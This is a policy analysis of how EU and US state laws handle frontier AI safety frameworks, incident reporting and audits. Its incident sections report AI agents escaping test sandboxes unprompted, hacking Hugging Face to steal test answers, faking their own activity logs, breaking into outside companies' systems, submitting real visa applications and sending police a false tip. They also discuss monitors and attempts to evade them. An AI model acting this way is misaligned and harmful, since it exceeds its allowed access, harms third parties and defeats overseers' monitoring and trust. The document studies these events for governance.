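| **Add a margin and assign a tier** | 46%, tier 3 | Model report, with details of the margin | Summary in the transparency report |
| **Test the safeguard** | 3%, then 0.3% | Model report, including the filter's limitations | Summary in the transparency report |
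| **Decide on release** | Filtered version for the public | Model report, with a detailed justification | Summary of steps taken under the framework; no separate justification |
| **Assess use by staff** | Engineers use Heron unfiltered before release | Model report, as part of a description of the model's use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services |

A month later, a researcher publishes a technique that gets past the filter 5% of the time. If the developer stated in its model report that its justification would no longer hold at a failure rate of 1%, the developer must reassess Heron and may have to restrict it. In California, the developer's duty would depend on what it committed to in its framework about safeguards that fail after release.

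The wording of the framework matters just as much before release. Suppose a developer subject only to California law had promised to "assess cyber risks and apply appropriate safeguards". The score of 36% would not fall into any tier, so the developer could have released Heron with the first filter, and the Attorney General would have trouble showing that it had broken its promise.

### What companies were already doing

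Many of the Code's requirements were familiar to developers before it took effect. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. The study, published by an Oxford University research group in July 2025, found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures under those commitments.

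The compliance cost of these measures is therefore probably modest for companies that already had such practices. But even if five companies have relevant passages in their documents, most of the more than a dozen companies may have none. The researchers also didn't assess legal compliance, and a passage can be relevant to a measure without fully meeting it.

SB 53 also affects developers unevenly. In Lawfare's reading, it formalises Anthropic's existing practices but requires disclosure from companies such as xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing.

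### How good the frameworks are

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI assessed how much these documents commit a company to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion received a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

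The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion, was 54%.

| Area, each a quarter of the total | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
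|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifying risks** | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| **Analysing and evaluating risks** | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| **Reducing risks** | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| **Governance** | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The biggest gaps were in the parts that would let an outsider predict a company's decision. No company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on numerical danger thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None set a firm number, comparable to Heron's 1% limit, for how well its safeguards against misuse must work. Nine had nothing on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

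Independent checks inside the companies were also rare. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies didn't mention internal audit. The frameworks did better on how a company decides whether to proceed with a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. But a clear decision procedure is of limited use to outsiders if the standard it applies is vague.

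Several frameworks also judged risk partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic said it might lower the safeguards its framework required if a rival had already built an equally dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It said it would also acknowledge the overall risk in that case and press the US government to act. Lowering safeguards for this reason makes sense for each company alone, but if every company reasons this way, one careless developer could lead them all to lower their standards.

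Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a cautious company with a short framework could score worse than a careless one with a long one. A company may also fail to follow its framework, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. The criteria measured whether a process was present, not its quality, and the researchers describe them as aspirational rather than a reflection of what is achievable now. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Most of the frameworks predate SB 53, so the scores reflect what companies wrote voluntarily and don't show whether the law has improved matters.

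The low grades are consistent with the Oxford comparison. Most companies could cite something on many of the topics that regulators care about, but few had committed to a specific action. The cost of complying therefore depends heavily on how precise the law requires companies to be.

### Weakened promises

During the study, two companies loosened their frameworks without a clear explanation. An earlier Google DeepMind framework had a threshold for substantially speeding up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version kept acceleration as a criterion but removed the number. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards.

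California partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to justify changes publicly, and the Code requires a log explaining how and why a developer changed its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally and published extensive reasons. Outsiders could judge the decision more easily, but they could no longer rely on the promise. ARI objects that SB 53 lets a company discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, even at the expense of public safety.

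### Vague promises and missing assessments

More broadly, ARI objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must contain. In its view, a company could in effect announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That is probably an exaggeration, since the framework has to cover both assessment and mitigation, but a few general sentences on each might well be enough. ARI also points out that a developer that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, unless the developer's own framework includes one.

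The penalties may encourage developers to make vague promises, because every precise promise gives them another way to break the law. A court could easily recognise a breach if a developer had promised to delay a release when more than 1% of attacks succeed, so the developer runs much less risk of a penalty by promising only "appropriate" safeguards.

This may already matter in Anthropic's case. In December 2025 the company published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", but Stelling and colleagues graded its older voluntary policy because that was more comprehensive. This is a single example, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for keeping the compliance document shorter.

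The internal-use summary also gives developers a reason to assess less. A developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so it has nothing to send if it hasn't made one. Its framework must cover this risk, but the developer could promise only narrow or infrequent assessments. A company that investigates thoroughly will have more to disclose, and may create records that a prosecutor could later use against it. There is no evidence yet that any developer has cut back its assessments for this reason.

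Companies in other industries have also been tempted to overlook risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear governance rules as a way to prevent this "strategic overlooking". It also argues that comprehensive documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. A developer accused of negligence could use its assessments to show that it had taken care. That helps a company that found little wrong or fixed the problems it found, but not one that found a serious danger and released the model anyway.

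SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also discourage openness. A contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, on the forum LessWrong, argued that it gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The law weakens this incentive by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, but companies are still safer saying nothing about anything the law doesn't require them to publish.

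*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is more optimistic. It accepts that outsiders would struggle to verify a report on internal use, but argues that developers have weak incentives to mislead. Even if that is right, a company can report honestly on the assessments it made and still have avoided the one most likely to produce unfavorable results.

Signatories of the Code can't take this route, because they must assess the four named risks before every major release. The Code also guards against empty frameworks by requiring measurable tiers and a justification for them. But it doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable, so a signatory could set its tiers too high, and the AI Office would need enough expertise to notice.

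### The case for flexible content

Legislators had reasons for leaving the content of frameworks open. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, he argued that rules for "a technology still in its infancy" had to be adaptable. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The argument is serious, though Singer isn't neutral, since he was a lead writer of the expert report the law draws on.

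The biology studies by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues gave very different answers about models of the same generation, so a legislature that had written either test into law in 2025 could have committed developers to years of misleading results. Fixed rules can also lead developers to focus on passing a particular test, even after researchers have found a better one.

Stelling and colleagues say that open-ended commitments may also be useful if frameworks are mainly a way for companies to learn, since nobody yet knows which practices work best. They are a bigger problem if the purpose is accountability, because an outsider can't check a promise that leaves every important choice to the company. SB 53 relies on frameworks for accountability, so it needs more precise commitments than companies have so far made voluntarily.

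A legal minimum would probably be easiest to set in governance, where the peer ceiling is 75% but the median is only 20%. Stelling and colleagues interpret this gap as a possible failure to adopt existing practices, such as risk committees and internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%, perhaps because good methods don't exist yet. A law could therefore require independent risk officers and internal audits now, while leaving developers more freedom in how they estimate the chance of a catastrophe. ARI's proposal would allow for this, because a federal agency would turn the industry's best practices into binding standards and update the rules as the technology changes.

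## How incidents must be handled and reported

A developer can test a model, judge its risks acceptable and still be wrong, and it often learns this from an incident. The laws regulate how incidents are reported much more closely than how they are handled. The state laws leave handling to each large developer's own response plan. The most detailed official instructions for handling incidents are American, voluntary and only a few weeks old.

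### From detection to record-keeping

Security teams already handle break-ins in four phases, which a workshop programme from the US standards institute NIST (2026) lists as preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. In that programme, Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. An agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as running code or filling in web forms, so it can also be the attacker.

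*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, covers that second possibility. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The paper's ten practices range from preparation to public disclosure.

The developer first has to notice that something is wrong. The agencies recommend monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. They also caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The president of the testing organisation METR told Congress in October that companies do almost exactly that, because they produce more data than people can read. Outsiders sometimes notice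 a problem first, so developers also need a channel for affected third parties to contact them.

Next, the developer classifies the event. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator placed on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If a hacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so those actions don't make the event a control incident. A "near miss" stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an engineer might find an open internet connection an hour before a hacking test begins. The agencies want companies to write their criteria and severity scores in advance, which should make it harder to play down an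 embarrassing event later.

The developer contains the incident by blocking or shutting down the agents. It needs to build the means to do this in advance, because agents can do a lot of damage before people have decided how to respond. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives, once they know the risks, to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project.

The developer must then notify the people affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a case of poor notification. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

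During the investigation, staff preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. They then write a report on what they learned and strengthen the controls before the agents resume work. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies also ask for tamper-resistant logs, which are particularly useful when the software under investigation can edit files.

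Developers have to start keeping records before an incident happens. The law firm network act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the early signs of an incident are often scattered, short-lived and easily overwritten, so the European Commission expects developers to collect them continuously. Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice must keep their incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

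### Who must report what, and by when

| | European Union | California | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Serious incident: death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident, of which there are four kinds | Essentially the same as California |
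| **Deadline** | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in imminent danger |
| **Recipient** | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New York: office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
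| **Content** | Seven items at first, two more by the final report | Date, reasons the event qualifies, short description, and whether it involved internal use | Little more than a date and a brief summary |

The AI Act requires only that developers report "without undue delay", and the European deadlines come from the Code. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline is shorter for infrastructure than for a death, likely in part because a failing power grid can go on endangering people while officials wait for the report.

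The first European report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and the developer's recommendations to the authorities. If the developer doesn't know something, it records the gap and sends what it has. It must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and adds a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, which can include data on near misses. European officials therefore learn about near misses mainly after a serious incident.

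According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, with fields that match the Code's list. Act legal would have expected the form to include a box showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it's unclear whether this will hold in practice.

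California requires far less. A developer could comply with SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, by filing a report of a few sentences. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to, whereas a Code signatory has to keep reporting until the matter is closed. Members of the public can also file reports, though the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review theirs.

California exempts the reports from public records requests. The office or the Attorney General can share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information. Anonymity will be hard to preserve if Brookings is right that the law covers only about five to eight companies. If a yearly report covers only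 one or two incidents, any detail might be enough to identify the developer.

European officials can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. US officials could therefore learn about an incident at a Californian company from European officials.

New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company active in all three states will have to meet the shorter deadline, but because the states define incidents in essentially the same way, regulators will mostly receive the same few reports sooner.

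California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. It doesn't limit the time before discovery, which may be the longest delay, so a developer with poor monitoring can miss an incident for months and still file on time. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the law had covered the event, a 15-day deadline would have started only in late September.

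### The Hugging Face breach under California law

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had been measuring how well the agents could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined them to a test environment without internet access.

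Without being told to, the agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

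In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this event under any of the three state laws, even if all of them had been in force. Yet it looks like the sort of event that an incident law should bring to light. Arnold and Llerena go through the four kinds of critical safety incident, which the three laws define identically.

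Three of them depend on actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the everyday sense, but nobody was hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the breach was far too small to qualify.

Reports of deaths and massive damage come too late to warn officials of the disaster, but officials could still learn something from them. Arnold and Llerena go a little too far when they object that such reports wouldn't tell officials anything they didn't already know. Officials would certainly hear about a billion-dollar cyberattack, but they might not know that a particular company's model had caused it.

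The remaining kind of incident requires no injury. To qualify, the breach would have to involve deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, occur outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and show materially increased catastrophic risk.

It isn't obvious that the agents deceived anyone. They got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The public facts in July didn't settle the matter. The case for deception is stronger now because METR's investigation later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

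The law's exception for tests seems narrower than some coverage suggests. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, noting that OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking skills on set tasks in a controlled environment and, as far as they know, hadn't planned for deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading seems better, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test.

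Arnold and Llerena consider the last part the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking skills raise the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. Someone who favours reporting could reply that SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and that the agents did both. That reply has some force, but it leaves open whether the breach showed that a disaster on the scale the law describes had become materially more likely.

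OpenAI could therefore have argued in good faith either way. The developer first judges whether an event is reportable, and is usually the only party with the facts. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is backwards, because officials need a report to find out whether there was deception or a greater risk to the public.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". The spokesperson is right about the law's purpose, since the state's AI regulator has little reason to care if criminals steal a payroll file from an AI company. But the reply doesn't fit this case well, because the company's own models carried out the attack and the company hadn't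 directed them to.

State Senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. He had an interest in saying so, because he was running for Congress. But even OpenAI, which opposed that bill, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

### The same breach under the AI Act

OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, since it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. Under the Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) expresses a similar doubt. *The EU AI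 Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) instead concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Fundamental rights are probably the most promising basis for requiring a report under the Act itself, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as one of them. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they had taken personal data, the case for a mandatory report would be much stronger.

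The question is easier for companies that signed the Code, as OpenAI did. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and gives cyberattacks as an example. A company that relies on the Code to show that it complies with the Act can't easily ignore that deadline, whatever a court might decide about the Act's definition. A developer that hasn't signed, such as Meta, could more easily argue that it didn't have to report.

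OpenAI also couldn't safely assume that the unreleased model was outside the Act. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. That matters a great deal for incidents during testing, when the most capable models often have the fewest safeguards.

Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. By November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European definition may be nearly as uncertain as the Californian one in a case like this, but the AI Office at least received a report it could assess.

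### More incidents, and a federal response

KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, but that other companies might have had them too. By late September, Meta and Google had also disclosed some. Models from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to the working systems of outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. Fischer and Presta write that Google had waited nearly two months and told the public only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They judge that no escape so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

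The publicly known cases may be a tiny fraction of the total. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken problematic steps, including attempts to escape test environments, get past safeguards and avoid monitors. Some of the episodes had happened in the real world.

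That number is better evidence of how much work it would take to sort incidents than of how much danger the public faced. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some episodes came from exercises in which testers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most aren't known to have caused real-world harm. Large counts are also unsurprising when companies run hundreds of thousands of tests. If a model misbehaved in 2% of 500,000 runs, the company would have 10,000 episodes to examine.

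The federal government began to set up a reporting process in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the episode prompted the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up in September.

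The task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day, 16 October.

The task force has no statutory authority to back its "must" (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), although it warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government has other ways to apply pressure, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil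 Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

By November the task force may have been trying a gentler approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. The evidence is weak, because this is a software company's blog post that cites one unnamed official, but reporting does carry a legal risk. As Hoefer explains, a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer would also want to know.

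Under California law, voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable against developers that opt to follow it. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet that standard.

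### Narrow and broad triggers

The federal definition of a control incident is much broader than any of the legal triggers. Applying the definitions to real events and to one common type of test result makes the differences clear.

| Event | State laws | AI Act and Code | Voluntary federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents break into Hugging Face** | No, according to California officials; arguable | Disputed under the Act; probably yes under the Code | Control incident |
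| **Model submits 20 visa applications** | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably a control incident |
| **Model sends police a false tip** | Almost certainly not | Probably not, unless it seriously harmed someone or infringed their rights | Probably a control incident |
| **Model tries to escape a test, and a safeguard stops it** | Only if it used deception and showed materially increased catastrophic risk | No, except as background to a serious incident | Probably a near miss |

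Legislators chose a narrow trigger so that the agency would get few enough reports to read each one closely, and so that developers wouldn't have to file one every time a model did something odd in a test. But the agency may hear nothing until people are hurt. California's office could have received no mandatory reports about these escapes all through the summer of 2026.

Near misses are the main thing a narrow trigger leaves out. Hoefer points out that an accident shows what failed once, while a collection of near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly. If five companies each found that an agent had tried to exploit the same weakness in a common testing tool, each might fix only its own copy, but an agency with all five reports could warn everyone else. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory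 reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to share such lessons routinely across the industry.

A broad trigger could overwhelm the agency with reports. If companies sent in 30,000 episodes a year and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 15,000 hours, or about eight full-time staff. A state could afford that, but recognising the few reports that matter is harder and takes people who understand both the models and the tests. Most reports would describe a model failing to get past a safeguard that worked. After reading a few thousand of those, a tired official could easily miss the one in which the safeguard had worked only by luck.

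Broad definitions also give companies more reason to monitor less, because a developer that must report every attempted escape to a regulator can reduce its count by detecting fewer of them. Similarly, a developer can avoid having to summarise a risk assessment by not making one. GovAI therefore suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly.

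Arnold and Llerena propose that the range of events developers must report should depend on how much work each report takes. When a report takes only a few sentences, as it does under the state laws, the law can require many more of them and reserve detailed reports for a narrower set of events. They would base the trigger on how much an event is likely to change officials' understanding of the risk. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures could all qualify. A developer could send a simple notice while it is still containing the incident and a fuller account later.

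This would have covered the Hugging Face breach without any argument over the meaning of deception. But the developer would still have to judge what counts as "unexpected". A rule based on observable facts would be easier to enforce. For example, a state could require an individual report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems, and a periodic count of attempts that safeguards stopped. That would cover the breaches at Hugging Face and the three companies in Google's case, and would spare the agency individual reports on most of the tens of thousands of test episodes. It might miss the visa applications and the police tip, since anyone can submit a web form, so the rule would also need to cover unauthorised dealings with outsiders.

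Any such rule will need revising as officials learn which events are informative. NIST is still working out the basics for its own guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers and their customers among the areas for future work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California must decide how to sort the information it receives and ensure that it receives enough about serious incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services can decide how to sort the information, but the statute sets the reporting threshold, so lowering it would probably take a new law. New York's office will have more freedom because it can write its own rules.

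## Outside audits and enforcement

A state depends on developers to notice incidents and describe them honestly, however low it sets its reporting threshold. Even a company that means to be open can miss some. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the testing organisation METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the fourth incident if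 it hadn't been preparing to share transcripts with an outsider.

Publishing more documents only partly solves the problem, because some details of the tests have to stay confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public documents also rarely show whether a company softened or withheld bad results. An outside auditor can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion, much as accountants do with a company's financial records.

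An auditor may be able to tell whether a company kept its promises but not whether those promises were strict enough. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model in the earlier example, had promised that fewer than 1% of attacks would get past its filter. An auditor could confirm from the test logs that only 3 of 1,000 did. It is harder to judge whether 1% was low enough, because that depends on how much damage a successful attacker could do and how much risk the public should bear.

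### The Illinois audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from transparency to verification. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. The Illinois duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts on the same day, so the first audit reports may not appear until well into 2028.

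The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and after a harsh report it could presumably look for a more lenient auditor the following year.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it must also explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The report must cover the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Suppose a developer promised in its framework to have outsiders attack the safeguards of every new model, but skipped this for one of its four releases that year. The auditor would have to report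 the omission, decide whether the developer had still substantially complied, and suggest how to prevent a repeat.

Lawyers differ on how much the audit covers. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering the act's framework requirements, while Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the act's obligations in general. If it covers all the obligations, the auditor would also examine whether the developer had reported incidents on time, which would give officials a second opinion on which incidents were reportable.

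Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The officials who enforce the law therefore start with the same redacted report as the public, and get much less information than the European AI Office gets from companies that sign the Code.

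The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have such standards for company finances, but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for working with outside AI assessors as nascent. Early auditors will probably have to decide for themselves what counts as enough evidence, so two competent firms could reach different conclusions about the same company.

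Illinois will accept federal rules as a substitute for its own only if they also require independent audits, so developers can't easily avoid the audit through a weaker federal law. California and New York have no such condition.

### What regulators can do themselves

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models instead of relying on what they send in. Suppose Heron's model report gave the filter's failure rate as 0.3%, but researchers across Europe were getting past it far more often. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the office could demand the test logs. If the logs didn't settle the matter, it could evaluate Heron itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It could also require access to the model through its API or to its source code. If the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the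 Commission could require stronger safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information. Without these fines, a company with something to hide might obstruct an inspection rather than submit to it.

The Commission may soon use these powers formally. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the office could inspect a model on the market but might have no authority over the same model before release, when its developer was testing it with the safeguards off.

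The state attorneys general enforce their laws by suing. SB 53 does not give California's Attorney General the right to test a model, so a case has to begin with other evidence, such as a whistleblower's account, an incident report or a public statement that turns out to be false. In Illinois, the audit will be another source of evidence. If an auditor finds that a developer broke its own framework, the Attorney General has the outline of a case, and skipping the audit is itself a violation.

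Levi and colleagues note that the Illinois Attorney General has exclusive authority to enforce the act through civil suits, and Morrison Foerster adds that the act gives private citizens no right to sue. An attorney general with many other priorities may reasonably hesitate to spend years on a technical case for a first penalty of at most $1 million. A developer might worry more about the publication of a bad audit than about the fine.

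### How much confidence an audit can give

An audit can range from reading a company's own report to spending months in its offices. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to trust an auditor's approval.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
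| **AAL-2** | More non-public information and less trust in the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| **AAL-3 and AAL-4** | Progressively fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Firmer conclusions about the whole company; at AAL-4, that it hasn't materially deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

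Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. At the lowest level, Heron's auditor might read the test results and ask a few questions. At the next level, the auditor might look for signs that engineers had trained Heron on the test networks, and ask whoever set the 1% limit what the alternatives were. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive files to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

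Even AAL-2 doesn't rule out deliberate deception by a company. To rule it out, an auditor would need to know that the model it tested was the one in use, that the logs were complete and that no other team was running a more dangerous version. The paper proposes research and pilot projects to make this verification possible.

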